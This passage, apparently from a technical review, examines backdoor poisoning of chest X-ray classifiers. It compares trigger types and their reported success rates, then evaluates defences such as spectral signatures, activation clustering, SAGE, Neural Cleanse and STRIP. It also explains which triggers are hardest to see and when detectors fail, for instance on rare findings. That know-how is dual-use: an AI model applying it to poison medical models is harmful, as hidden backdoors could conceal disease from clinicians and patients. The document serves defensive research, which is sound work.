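A patch replaces only a few pixels of the X-ray. Some other triggers change nearly every pixel slightly, so a person has no single spot to notice. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sort triggers into patches, blended or frequency-based changes, transformations, and semantic features, which are part of the scene itself. A pacemaker would be a semantic trigger on a chest X-ray.

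### Faint overlays and noise

The simplest whole-image trigger is a second picture laid faintly over the X-ray. The formula is the same as in the patch experiment, x′ = x(1 − m) + rm, but m is a small number such as 0.15 at every pixel, instead of 1 inside a square and 0 outside it. A pixel with a brightness of 180 in the X-ray and 60 in the overlay becomes 180 × 0.85 + 60 × 0.15 = 162.

A change of 18 levels could pass for texture over the lungs, where brightness already varies. The overlay would be easier to see against the black background beside the patient, where an overlay pixel of 200 would raise black to 30 and a faint outline might show.

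The overlay can also be random noise. Grainy noise is hard to see but, like other fine detail, may be lost when the image is shrunk, so Kulkarni and colleagues trained the program that makes their X-Mark watermarks to avoid such noise. Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) tried patterned noise on skin and brain images in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*. Some other methods train a second network to generate different noise for each image.

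### Frequency blending

Any greyscale image is a sum of wave patterns, each made of evenly spaced light and dark bands. A pattern's amplitude is the contrast between its bands, and its phase is their position. The edge of a rib appears where the bands of many patterns line up, so the phases carry most of the information about where things are. Changing the amplitudes alters shading and contrast but leaves the anatomy roughly in place.

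Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, used this to hide a trigger. They took an everyday photograph and blended its amplitudes into those of a medical image:

A′ = (1 − α)A_image + αA_photo

They did this only for the broadest bands, about 4 percent of all the patterns, and left every phase unchanged. With α at 0.15, a pattern with an amplitude of 100 in the medical image and 40 in the photograph ends up at 91. Its bands stay in place and lose 9 percent of their contrast. The image's average brightness shifts by the same rule. Because the result depends on both images, the trigger changes each medical image differently.

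Feng and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of medical images, none of them chest X-rays. A ResNet50 sorted 25,331 skin photographs into eight diagnoses, with a poisoning rate of 10 percent. A second system outlined kidneys and tumours on CT scans from 210 cases, with a rate of 30 percent. A third drew boxes around instruments and visual artifacts in 2,147 frames of endoscopy video, with a rate of 20 percent.

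The attack success rate means something different in each test. For the skin photographs, it is the share of triggered images that the model labels as the target diagnosis. For the CT scans, it is the share of tumour pixels that the model labels as ordinary kidney, and for the video, the share of artifacts that it labels as instruments. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Trigger | Skin, clean accuracy | Skin, success | Kidney CT, success | Endoscopy, success |
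|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | – | – | – |
| White patch, 6 × 6 pixels | 86.1 | 99.9 | 64.8 | 10.5 |
| Faint overlay | 85.9 | 99.9 | 67.6 | 16.3 |
| Smooth warp | 85.3 | 99.4 | 21.7 | 10.6 |
| Frequency blending | 85.4 | 99.5 | 71.4 | 16.6 |

All four triggers worked almost every time on skin photographs, and frequency blending did not succeed more often than the others. Its success rate was still 94.9 percent when α was reduced to 0.05. Changing the target diagnosis also made almost no difference.

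The lead on CT scans is uncertain because the gap between frequency blending and the overlay is only 4 percentage points, while success varied across the three rounds of testing by about 5 points for frequency blending and 6 for the overlay. There is also no figure for how often an unpoisoned model mistakes tumour for kidney, which matters because the unpoisoned model was not very good at finding tumours. Its outlines overlapped the true ones by only 56 percent. Frequency blending reduced this overlap on clean scans to 55 percent. Every trigger mostly failed on endoscopy video.

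Feng and colleagues judged by eye how visible the changes were, using pictures of the difference between original and altered images, and gave no numerical similarity scores. The changes look natural on skin photographs. On CT scans, abnormal shading appeared once α exceeded 0.2, while the success rate kept rising, to 78 percent at 0.4. Chest X-rays are also grey and smoothly shaded, so the same limit could apply.

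A backdoor trained to respond to the amplitudes of one photograph may also respond to those of others. When Feng and colleagues blended in other photographs instead of the chosen one, the backdoor still activated 83 percent of the time. They reduced this to 7 percent by adding training images that were blended with other photographs but kept their correct labels. In the skin experiment, this doubled the share of altered training images from 10 to 20 percent. They also report that the method evades several defences.

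### Smooth warping

A warping trigger stretches the image slightly. Each pixel takes its brightness from a nearby point, and the distance and direction to that point change gradually across the image. *WaNet* (2021) introduced this kind of trigger, with shifts small enough to escape notice. On a chest X-ray, a rib might curve a little more or the edge of the heart might move slightly. A radiologist who has never seen the original would have trouble noticing the change, because chests vary in shape.

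The network may learn the tiny pixel-level artifacts that warping leaves behind instead of the warp itself, as the first networks in *WaNet* did. One likely source of these artifacts is blur. If a pixel takes its value from a point halfway between neighbours of 100 and 140, it becomes 120, and fine detail softens. A hospital's software also mixes neighbouring pixels when it shrinks an X-ray, so these artifacts might not survive. *WaNet* addressed the problem by training on images with other warps and correct labels, and Feng and colleagues adapted that idea for their photographs.

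Warping succeeded on 99 percent of skin photographs but only 22 percent of tumour pixels. Feng and colleagues attribute the failure to the task, because outlining a tumour requires a correct label for each pixel and warping moves the pixels. This explanation gives no reason to expect a failure on chest X-rays, because DenseNet121 labels the image as a whole.

### Clean-label poisoning

An attacker can combine clean-label poisoning with a patch, an overlay or another trigger. The attacker may also use adversarial changes or an image-generating model to disturb the genuine signs of disease, so that the network relies on the trigger. A person might still see the trigger or the disturbed anatomy. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes that clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate and still succeed less often than attacks with false labels.

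Some clean-label attacks need no trigger. In a feature-collision attack, the attacker chooses one image and alters correctly labelled training images until the network's activations for them resemble those for the chosen image. After training, the model tends to give the chosen image the same label as the altered ones. This has limited use against a patient, because the attacker needs the exact X-ray before training and the patient's next X-ray will differ.

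### Results on chest X-rays

Kulkarni and colleagues provide the broadest comparison on full-size chest X-rays. They tested six attacks on ResNet18, including the patch attack described earlier, all with "No Finding" as the target label. The last column of the table gives LPIPS, which uses a trained network's activations to measure how different two images look. It is 0 for identical images.

| Trigger | Labels of altered images | Clean accuracy | Success | LPIPS |
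|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.9% | – | – |
| Patch | False | 80.7% | 100% | 0.009 |
| Faint overlay | False | 83.2% | 97.3% | 0.003 |
| Smooth warp | False | 82.5% | 16.8% | 0.004 |
| Label-Consistent | Correct | 80.7% | 100% | 0.009 |
| SSCL-BW, image-specific marks | Correct | 82.9% | 100% | 0.023 |
| X-Mark, image-specific marks | Correct | 84.9% | 100% | 0.020 |

The faint overlay had nearly the same success as the patch and the lowest LPIPS. However, LPIPS is a poor guide to what a person would notice. A small patch leaves almost all of the image unchanged, so it scores better than X-Mark even if the patch is plainly visible and X-Mark's marks are not.

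Five of the six poisoning methods gave the attacker high success. The warp succeeded only 16.8 percent of the time, and that figure probably includes X-rays that the network would have called normal without any trigger. Training time may have contributed to the low figure, since Kulkarni and colleagues trained for 5 epochs, while Feng and colleagues trained for 200 on the skin photographs. Resizing may also have contributed. If the warp shifted pixels by 2 on an image 1,024 pixels wide, shrinking the image to 224 would reduce the shift to less than half a pixel.

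The three clean-label results are weaker evidence than they appear. The Label-Consistent row has exactly the same figures as the ordinary patch row, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. SSCL-BW shares X-Mark's weakness that the marks have some effect even without poisoning. SSCL-BW's marks raised the average probability of the target label by 0.29 in an unpoisoned network, compared with 0.87 in a poisoned one.

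Several poisoned networks were up to 3 percentage points more accurate on clean images than the unpoisoned one. Poisoning is unlikely to have improved them, so the differences in clean accuracy are weak evidence of which trigger does the least damage.

*Poisoned Lung*, the Aalborg thesis, applies frequency triggers to chest X-rays. Its evaluation covers attack success, clean performance, visual inspection of the images, and control tests of whether the backdoor responds only to its own trigger. These controls matter most for frequency triggers, because other photographs readily set off the backdoor in the skin experiment. The thesis's general finding that overall performance stays high doesn't mean that its patch, warp and frequency triggers work equally well.

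The thesis also tested ShrinkPad, a defence that makes each image slightly smaller and then adds a border to restore its original size. This moves and shrinks any trigger, so the network may no longer recognise it. ShrinkPad weakened only some of the attacks, and its effect depended on the trigger's type and design.

ShrinkPad looked much more effective on CIFAR-10 photographs. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), shrinking the images by 4 pixels reduced the success rate by more than 90 percent for a patch, an overlay and a clean-label attack. Those images were 32 pixels wide, so 4 pixels was an eighth of their width, equivalent to 28 pixels on a 224-pixel X-ray.

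ShrinkPad should work better against some triggers than others. Moving the image should weaken a patch that always sits in one place, but not the randomly placed patch in the DenseNet121 experiment, because the network had already learned to respond to that patch anywhere. Frequency blending should also survive the movement, because moving an image changes the phases of its wave patterns but hardly affects their amplitudes. The added border and the change of size could still weaken this trigger.

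Mirror-flipping the image before classification is a simpler defence. It worked against the patch and the overlay on CIFAR-10, but not against the clean-label attack, which used a symmetrical trigger. It would probably give little protection to a network trained with random flips, as CheXNet was, because the network would learn the flipped trigger too.

### Whether further training removes the trigger

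A hospital may continue training a model on its own X-rays before using it. Matsuo and Takemoto (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks to Deep Neural Network-Based System for COVID-19 Detection*, tested whether a backdoor survives this further training. They used a patch as the trigger, so their results give little evidence of how long a backdoor triggered by an overlay or a warp would last.

Their model was COVID-Net, an open-source network that sorts chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. They split its data into two halves. In the first half, they added a nearly white 5-by-5-pixel square to 698 of the 6,978 training images, each 480 by 480 pixels, and gave those images false labels. They continued training the existing model on this half for 50 epochs. Then, to simulate an unsuspecting user, they trained the poisoned model for another 20 epochs on the 6,980 clean images in the second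 half.

| Target label | Success before clean training | Success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.3% | 80.7% | 88.7% | 91.3% |
| Other pneumonia | 99.3% | 60.0% | 78.7% | 96.0% |
| COVID-19 | 100% | 73.3% | 87.3% | 90.7% |

The success rates need adjusting because Matsuo and Takemoto counted every triggered test image that received the target label, including the third of test images that already belonged to that class. A perfect model unaffected by the trigger would therefore show a 33 percent success rate. Without those images, the success rates after clean training are at least 71, 40 and 60 percent. Ordinary mistakes can explain only a small part of these rates. With pneumonia as the target, for example, the retrained model misclassified 6 of its 150 clean test images.

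Clean training therefore weakened the backdoor without removing it and made it harder to suspect. The original model scored 94.3 percent and the poisoned pneumonia version only 78.7, although Matsuo and Takemoto call the poisoned models' accuracy "slightly lower." A hospital that tested the pneumonia version might well have rejected it, but after clean training it scored 96.0 percent, higher than the original.

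They also tried an untargeted attack, in which the trigger is meant to produce a wrong label that depends on the true one. It succeeded on 86.7 percent of images at first and on roughly 10 percent after clean training. Their table appears to have the final success rate and the clean accuracy swapped. If so, the correct figures are 11.3 percent success and 86.7 percent accuracy, and ordinary errors could account for all of the remaining successes.

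### How the triggers compare

The table combines measured success rates with inferences about visibility and shrinking based on how each trigger is built. Few of the entries on shrinking come from direct tests on X-rays.

| Trigger | What a person might see | Effect of shrinking the X-ray | Evidence on chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | A distinct spot | Can erase a patch of a few pixels | Strongest: near 100% success on three different networks |
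| Faint overlay or noise | A ghostly picture or grain, especially on black | Removes fine grain, keeps broad shapes | 97% success for an overlay in one comparison by Kulkarni and colleagues |
| Frequency blending | A slight change in shading or contrast | Should keep broad bands | Limited to *Poisoned Lung* |
| Smooth warp | Slightly altered outlines | Reduces the shifts and blurs fine artifacts | Weak: 17% success in the same comparison, plus a test in *Poisoned Lung* |
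| Image-specific marks with correct labels | Faint changes to the anatomy | X-Mark's design favours marks that survive | 100% success, but the marks also affect unpoisoned networks |

The faint overlay is currently the most credible alternative to a patch on chest X-rays, although the evidence comes from ResNet18 rather than DenseNet121. Frequency blending may be harder to see, but its near-perfect success rate was measured on skin photographs.

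All the whole-image triggers are harder for an attacker to apply than a patch. A technician could imitate a patch by placing a small metal object beside the patient, but blending in a photograph's amplitudes or warping an X-ray by a set pattern requires software and access to the digital file before it reaches the classifier.

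## Finding poisoned images in the training set

A team can look for poisoned images before training DenseNet121, by checking files, labels and records, or after training, by examining the activations the network produces for each training image. The best-known detectors use these activations to search each class for an unusual minority. This is a problem for chest X-rays, because the poisoned images labeled with a rare finding may outnumber the genuine ones.

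### Checks that need no trained model

Provenance records show where each image came from, who handled it and when. Checking them can reveal an image that matches no examination in the hospital's archive, or a label that changed after the radiologist signed the report. But if a technician poisons an image by placing a metal object beside the patient during the X-ray, the records will look normal.

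Such records are often poor. DICOM, the standard format for medical scans, stores details of the examination in each file's header. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* found that the description field stated the view in only 56.5 percent of 22,274 files, and that 2.9 percent of those entries would have mislabeled a side view as frontal. A wrong header is therefore weak evidence of tampering. Collections assembled from several websites are even harder to trace. The survey *Deep Learning Approaches for Detecting COVID-19 From Chest X-Ray Images* says that some of them very likely contain duplicate images, and recommends an automated search for them. That search could also help find poisoned images, since subtracting a clean copy from an altered one would reveal the trigger.

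File hashes reveal edits made to the images after publication, and to the labels if the publisher also hashed the label file. A resized copy never has the same hash as the original, even if nobody tampered with it, so a team that wants this protection has to download the originals and resize them itself.

The simplest label audit counts how often each label occurs. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) describes this as ineffective because the label counts in its untouched data were already very uneven. Counting works better when the team knows roughly what the counts should be, for example from an earlier release of the same dataset. Label audits cannot catch clean-label poisoning, in which the poisoned images have correct labels.

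Automated quality checks work on the images themselves. AutoQC, the software in the *Pipeline* study, finds letters and side markers and paints over them to match the surroundings. It removed them completely from 88.5 percent of test radiographs, and another 8.9 percent had none. It also cropped more than half of the images. Either step could remove a trigger near the edge of the film, especially one that resembles lettering.

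AutoQC is less promising for finding a small patch over the lungs. It flagged only 34 percent of poor-quality images, mainly because it missed those with scratches or dead pixels, the faults most like a patch. It flagged every image with other faults, such as blur or low contrast, so it might detect a crude overlay. It took about 17 seconds per image on 100 processors and a graphics card. At that rate, checking ChestX-ray14 would take 22 days.

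### Spectral signatures

A poisoned network reaches the target label by two routes. Genuine cases activate features of the disease, and poisoned images activate features of the trigger. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this difference to separate them:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the images with one label and record a list of activations aᵢ for each. In DenseNet121, this could be the 1,024 averages that feed the output layer.
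3. Subtract the group's mean list, ā, from each image's list.
4. Find v, the direction in which the results vary most.
5. Give each image the score sᵢ = ((aᵢ − ā) · v)², its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
6. Remove the images with the highest scores, repeat for the other labels, and retrain from scratch.

If the genuine images lie around 0 along v, the poisoned ones lie around 10, and 5 percent of the group is poisoned, the mean is 0.5. A typical genuine image then scores (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25 and a typical poisoned one scores (10 − 0.5)² = 90.25, so the poisoned images score highest.

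The defender has to guess how many images to remove. Tran and colleagues took the largest number of images that the attacker might have poisoned and removed 1.5 times that many from every class. If the attacker could poison at most 250 images in CIFAR-10, that means removing 375 from each of the ten classes, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images would be clean.

On CIFAR-10, the method of Tran and colleagues usually removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. In the worst case reported, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2 to 2.0 percent, close to the 1.2 percent of a network trained on clean data. The method also worked when cats and dogs were merged into a single class, which is mildly encouraging for X-rays, where images with the same finding vary a great deal. It failed on raw pixels, so the defender has to train the suspect network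 first.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) also begins by training a network on the suspect data and sorting the activations by label. It then compresses each image's activations to 10 numbers and applies k-means, an algorithm that divides the images into a chosen number of groups. Here there are two groups, and each image is assigned to the one whose centre is nearer.

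K-means produces two groups even if the class is clean, so the defender must decide whether the smaller one is suspicious. The quickest way to judge is by its size. When 15 percent of a handwritten-digit class was poisoned, the class split almost exactly 85 to 15. Clean classes usually split more evenly, and the most uneven split was 70 to 30.

The defender can check a suspect group more reliably by training a new network without it, then using that network to classify the group. The new network mostly assigns clean images their current label and poisoned images the label they had before the attacker changed it. In six tests on images of digits, it assigned 90 to 98 percent of the removed poisoned images to their original class.

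Activation clustering found nearly every poisoned example among handwritten digits, small traffic signs and film reviews. It could be less reliable on chest X-rays, because accidental labelling errors can also form a cluster. For example, it might well separate the mislabelled emphysema images in ChestX-ray14 from the true cases. A network retrained without those images might then classify them differently from their labels, so they could be mistaken for poisoned images although no attacker was involved.

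### Both detectors on chest X-ray thumbnails

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) appears to be the only test of these detectors on poisoned chest X-rays. Tamang trained small ResNets on PneumoniaMNIST and, for comparison, CIFAR-10. PneumoniaMNIST's 4,708 training thumbnails are a weak substitute for full-size X-rays. The trigger was a white 3-by-3-pixel patch near the bottom right corner. On PneumoniaMNIST the target label was "normal", so the backdoor hid pneumonia. Tamang tested poisoning rates of 0, 1, 5 and 10 percent, training five networks with different random seeds at each rate on each dataset, 40 in all.

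He replaced each spectral score with the image's rank within its class, from 0 to 1. For clustering, he flagged the smaller group only if it made up at most 35 percent of its class. The combined score is the average of the two results:

g = ½ × (spectral rank) + ½ × (1 if flagged by clustering, otherwise 0)

In the next table, AUROC measures how well each score ranks poisoned images above clean ones.

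| Dataset and poisoning rate | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Spectral AUROC | Poisoned images found by clustering | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST, 0% | 2.9% | 86.6% | – | – | – |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 1% | 98.9% | 86.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 5% | 99.9% | 86.2% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 10% | 100% | 75.6% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
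| CIFAR-10, 0% | 3.9% | 77.9% | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 91.7% | 76.8% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 96.5% | 76.2% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 97.2% | 76.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

On PneumoniaMNIST, clustering found almost every poisoned image. Spectral signatures score lower as the poisoning rate rises, mostly because images are ranked within each class. Every class therefore has images near rank 1, even the pneumonia class, which contains no poison. A detector that ranked every poisoned image above every genuine one in the target class would score only 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900 at the three rates. Tamang's results almost reach those limits.

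The combined score beat spectral signatures alone, but Tamang doesn't show that it beats clustering alone. He also tried a stricter rule that flags an image only if clustering flags it and its spectral score ranks in the top tenth of its class. In one run at the 5 percent rate, the target class had 1,449 images, 235 of them poisoned. The rule could flag at most 145 images, and all 145 it flagged were poisoned. Clustering alone flagged all 235 poisoned images and no clean ones.

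Average accuracy on PneumoniaMNIST at 10 percent is low largely because one network scored 46.8 percent, worse than always answering "pneumonia". The other four averaged 82.8 percent. Tamang does not explain the low score.

Both detectors failed on CIFAR-10 at the 10 percent poisoning rate, although the backdoor worked 97.2 percent of the time. Clustering flagged none of the 50,000 training images in any of the five runs, and the spectral detector performed close to chance. Because clustering flagged nothing, the combined score depended on the spectral rank alone and was no better than the spectral detector.

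Clustering raised no false alarms on unpoisoned PneumoniaMNIST or in three of the five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. In the other two runs, it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 clean images, about 3 percent of the dataset each time. Tamang doesn't explain these false alarms, but a single clean class splitting unevenly in each run would produce them. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, so the flagged images would make up 34.6 and 30.0 percent of one class, both within the 35 percent limit. Chen and colleagues had already seen clean classes split 70 to 30.

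### When poisoned images are no longer the minority

The collapse is easier to understand from the share of the target class that is poisoned. If p is the poisoning rate, q is the target label's original share of the dataset, and all the poisoned images come from outside that class, the poisoned share is

p / (q + p)

In PneumoniaMNIST, 25.8 percent of the training images were originally normal. If 10 percent of the training set is poisoned and relabeled as normal, the poisoned share of the normal class is 0.10 / (0.258 + 0.10), or about 28 percent. This matches Tamang's count of 471 poisoned images among 1,685. Each CIFAR-10 class starts with 10 percent of the images, so at the same rate the poisoned share of the target class is 0.10 / 0.20, or 50 percent.

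Clustering probably found nothing because the poisoned images made up half of the target class. If k-means separated them from the genuine images, both groups would be well above the 35 percent limit below which a group is flagged. Tamang did not inspect the groups, so he treats this explanation as unconfirmed. At the 5 percent poisoning rate, poisoned images made up a third of the target class, which was already close to the limit.

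He has no explanation for the failure of spectral signatures, which don't use the limit. A possible explanation is that the guarantee in Tran and colleagues' paper applies only if less than half of the class is poisoned. In the example with genuine images around 0 and poisoned ones around 10, a half-poisoned class has its mean at 5, so both groups score 25 and the score doesn't separate them.

The same arithmetic is worrying for rare findings on X-rays. The next table gives calculated shares, not experimental results.

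| Original share of images with the label | Similar finding in ChestX-ray14 | Poisoned share at p = 0.1% | At p = 1% | At p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | Effusion | 1% | 8% | 45% |
| 2% | Oedema | 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.2% | Hernia | 33% | 83% | 98% |

Poisoned images make up half of the images labelled with a finding when the poisoning rate equals that finding's original share of the training set. If five of every six images labelled as hernia (83 percent) were poisoned, the mean in the same example would be about 8.3, so genuine hernias would score 69 and poisoned images 3. Spectral signatures would then remove the genuine cases first, and clustering would flag them as the smaller group. A network retrained on the remaining images would learn "hernia" almost entirely from the trigger. Counting the labels might work better here, since hernia labels would be six times as common as before.

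Poisoned images are also hard to detect when they make up a very small share of the group being examined. The guarantee of Tran and colleagues requires the means of the clean and poisoned images to be at least √(6/ε) standard deviations apart, where ε is the poisoned share. That is about 4 at a share of 33 percent and 24 at 1 percent. Detection can succeed with less separation, but a small share still helps an attacker whose trigger makes the model miss disease. If the attacker removes a finding's label from 1 percent of all images and the finding was originally present in 2 percent, the altered images make up only about 1 percent of those labeled as not having it.

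### Several findings in one image

Both detectors work best when each image has only one label. When a radiograph can have several, the main difference among images labeled effusion may be whether the heart is enlarged or which hospital took the image. The direction v, or the split between the two clusters, could then reflect that difference instead of the trigger.

One way to adapt the detectors is to group the images by finding, with many images in several groups. Testing both the presence and the absence of 14 findings would require 28 groups, each of which could produce false alarms.

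Grouping images by their exact combination of labels would make each group more uniform, but 14 findings allow 16,384 combinations, so many groups would be tiny or empty. This grouping would suit the DenseNet121 attack of Nwadike and colleagues, who gave every poisoned image only the target finding, because all the poisoned images would fall into one group. But at their 40 percent poisoning rate, about 85 percent of the images labelled with a finding as common as effusion would be poisoned, so the detectors would again be working with mostly poisoned images. A third possibility is to weight the 1,024 activations by the output weights for one finding before analysing its group, which should reduce the influence of the other diseases. No published study appears to have tested any of these adaptations on chest X-rays.

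*Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) describes the one attempt on photographs. It poisoned the labels of street scenes and other everyday pictures so that the model predicted a truck that wasn't there whenever a person, a car and a traffic light appeared together. Activation clustering, applied to all the training images labelled "truck", whatever else they showed, split them into groups of 56 and 44 percent and did not flag the poisoning. An artificial patch might be easier to find than this combination of ordinary objects. *Defending against Clean-Image Backdoor Attack in Multi-Label Classification* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) presents a later defence, which repairs the trained model and leaves the dataset unchanged.

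### Features from a network that never saw the labels

Spectral signatures and clustering both examine a network that has already learned the false labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested whether this makes them less effective, using FLIP, an attack that changes carefully chosen labels and no images. With 3 percent of the labels changed on CIFAR-10, adding a faint wave pattern to pictures of trucks made the network classify 99.7 percent of them as deer, although no training image contained the pattern. The usual attack requires training images that contain the pattern, so FLIP makes people who control only the labels more dangerous, at least on small photographs.

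Dey and Islam checked whether each image's label agreed with the labels of the most similar images. In an attack that labeled dogs as cats, this check had an AUROC of 0.546 when they measured similarity with activations from the small poisoned network. The AUROC was 0.967 with activations from DINOv2, a public image network that had never seen the labels. It was 0.995 when the small network was trained on correct labels instead, so the false labels had made its activations less useful for this check.

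They also compared each image with the average of every class, again using DINOv2. The table shows how many clean images each method deleted while catching 90 percent of the false labels. SPECTRE is a later version of spectral signatures that is less sensitive to outliers.

| Method | Clean images lost, trucks to deer | Clean images lost, dogs to cats |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Never caught 90% |
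| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Never caught 90% |
| Class averages with DINOv2 | 69 | 2,082 |

The first three methods were probably at a disadvantage because FLIP leaves no trigger in the training images for them to find. Cleaning with class averages and retraining reduced attack success to 0.2 percent for trucks and 24.3 percent for dogs. But when the attacker chose labels to evade the class-average check, the check caught only 1.4 percent of those labels.

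An X-ray version could replace DINOv2 with a foundation model trained on unlabelled radiographs, but it would need a different threshold for comparing labels among similar images. Dey and Islam treated a label as suspicious when most of the similar images had a different one. In ChestX-ray14, only 1.2 percent of images are labelled with pneumonia. Even if the label were ten times as common among the images most similar to a true pneumonia case, 88 percent of them would lack it, and the check would flag the true case.

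### Starting from a few verified images

Some newer methods start with images that an expert has checked. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) tracks how the loss on each image changes during training and removes images whose pattern differs from that of a small clean set. On X-rays, accidental label errors might also produce unusual patterns. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) requires at least one clean image per class.

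*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses verified poisoned images as well as clean ones. Its standard set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A separate network, trained on other photographs, measures how similar each remaining training image is to these 22. The image's score is a weighted average of the verified labels (1 for poisoned, 0 for clean), with more weight on the most similar images. SAGE removes images that score 0.5 or more. An image equally similar to all 22 would score 2/22, or 0.09, and stay. An image is removed only if the poisoned examples have, on average, at least ten times the weight of the clean ones.

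SAGE is designed for clean-label poisoning. Abbasi and colleagues consider simple spectral filters and label checks weak against this type of attack. Han and colleagues tested SAGE on four clean-label backdoors at a 1 percent poisoning rate. The table gives the attack success rate after cleaning and retraining.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
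| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 34% |

SAGE was the most consistent of these defences, but it left a usable backdoor in every case. It did better against clean-label attacks that need no trigger, finding at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average. Between 35 and 51 percent of the images it removed were clean.

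SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images when Han and colleagues picked its clean examples at random, compared with roughly 200 when they took the same number from each class. An X-ray version would therefore need verified examples of every finding, including the rare ones. Han and colleagues also warn that SAGE may perform worse on medical images, because they trained the similarity network on everyday photographs.

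The hardest part may be finding the first poisoned images. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which professional annotators missed over 86 percent of the poisoned images that had subtle changes and correct labels. If an attacker had poisoned 250 of the 112,120 images in ChestX-ray14, even an expert who never missed one would have to examine about 900 random images, on average, to find two.

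## Testing and repairing a trained classifier

A hospital that buys a trained DenseNet121 rarely gets the training images, so it usually can't search them for poison. But it can use the model and a few hundred X-rays that its own radiologists have checked to look for a trigger hidden in the model, screen each new X-ray before relying on the prediction, or alter the model to try to remove a backdoor it hasn't found. The best-known methods for all three come from work on handwritten digits, traffic signs, faces and speech, where each input has exactly one correct label.

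### Searching for the trigger

If a white square makes a classifier label any X-ray as pneumothorax, changing a few pixels is enough to produce that label on every image. Producing any other label should take a much larger change. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to test classifiers for backdoors.

For each class t, a program looks for a patch that sends all the trusted images to t while covering as little of them as possible. The changed image is x′ = x(1 − m) + rm, the same formula as in the DenseNet121 attack, except that the mask m can now take any value from 0 to 1. The program leaves the model alone and adjusts m and r to minimise

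ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

Here f(x′) is the model's prediction for the changed image, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, and |m| is the sum of the values in the mask. The first term is small when the model assigns the changed images to t, and the second is small when the patch is small. The program tunes λ so that the model still assigns more than 99 percent of the images to t.

Suppose the smallest patches for five classes are 20, 90, 100, 105 and 110 in size. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 80, 10, 0, 5 and 10. The median of those distances is 10, and multiplying it by a standard constant of 1.4826 gives 14.8. The first class has an anomaly index of 80 / 14.8 = 5.4. An unusually small patch with an index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

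All six backdoored networks in the original tests had an index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2. The network most like an X-ray classifier recognised faces in 224-by-224-pixel images. Its trigger was a white square of 24 by 24 pixels, and the search found a patch in the right place but less than a third of the size. In another face network, with 1,283 labels, the test flagged the right label along with 23 harmless ones.

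The recovered patch can also help repair the network. Wang, Yao and colleagues added it to a fifth of the images in a clean sample, kept the correct labels, and trained each network on the sample once. Attack success fell from at least 97 percent to at most 6.7 percent. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, with the largest drop on traffic signs.

### Screening each new image

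Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, test the incoming image instead of the model. The software makes N copies of the image, blends each with a different trusted image and runs the model on the results. Blending obscures whatever an ordinary picture shows, so the model becomes unsure. A strong trigger survives the blending, and the model stays sure of the target label. The score is the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

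H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ

where pₙᵢ is the probability of class i for the nth blended image. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give an entropy of 1.5 bits, and 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.16. The hospital would calculate H for its trusted images and set a threshold that, say, 1 percent of them fall below. It would then distrust any new image below the threshold.

STRIP's score measures how uncertain a model is about blended pictures, although people often describe the method as checking whether the prediction changes. A model that confidently predicted a different class for every blend would also get a low score. The method works because blending usually makes a model less confident.

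With 100 blends and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, STRIP missed none of 2,000 triggered CIFAR-10 images. It missed 1.85 percent of handwritten digits with a white square. It also detected a faint cartoon covering the whole picture, but by a narrow margin, since the lowest score for a clean image was 0.0035 and the highest for a triggered one was 0.0024. Ten blends were enough on traffic signs and added about 6 milliseconds per image.

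False alarms would burden a radiology department more than the computing time. If the department takes 20,000 X-rays a month, a 1 percent false alarm rate would produce about 200 false alarms. If someone had put a trigger on ten of the X-rays, the staff would have to pick out those ten from about 210 flagged X-rays.

Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP may miss a trigger that works only on certain classes of image. One example would be a backdoor that hides pneumonia and responds only when the X-ray shows it. Blending the X-ray with normal ones weakens the signs of pneumonia, so the backdoor might stop responding.

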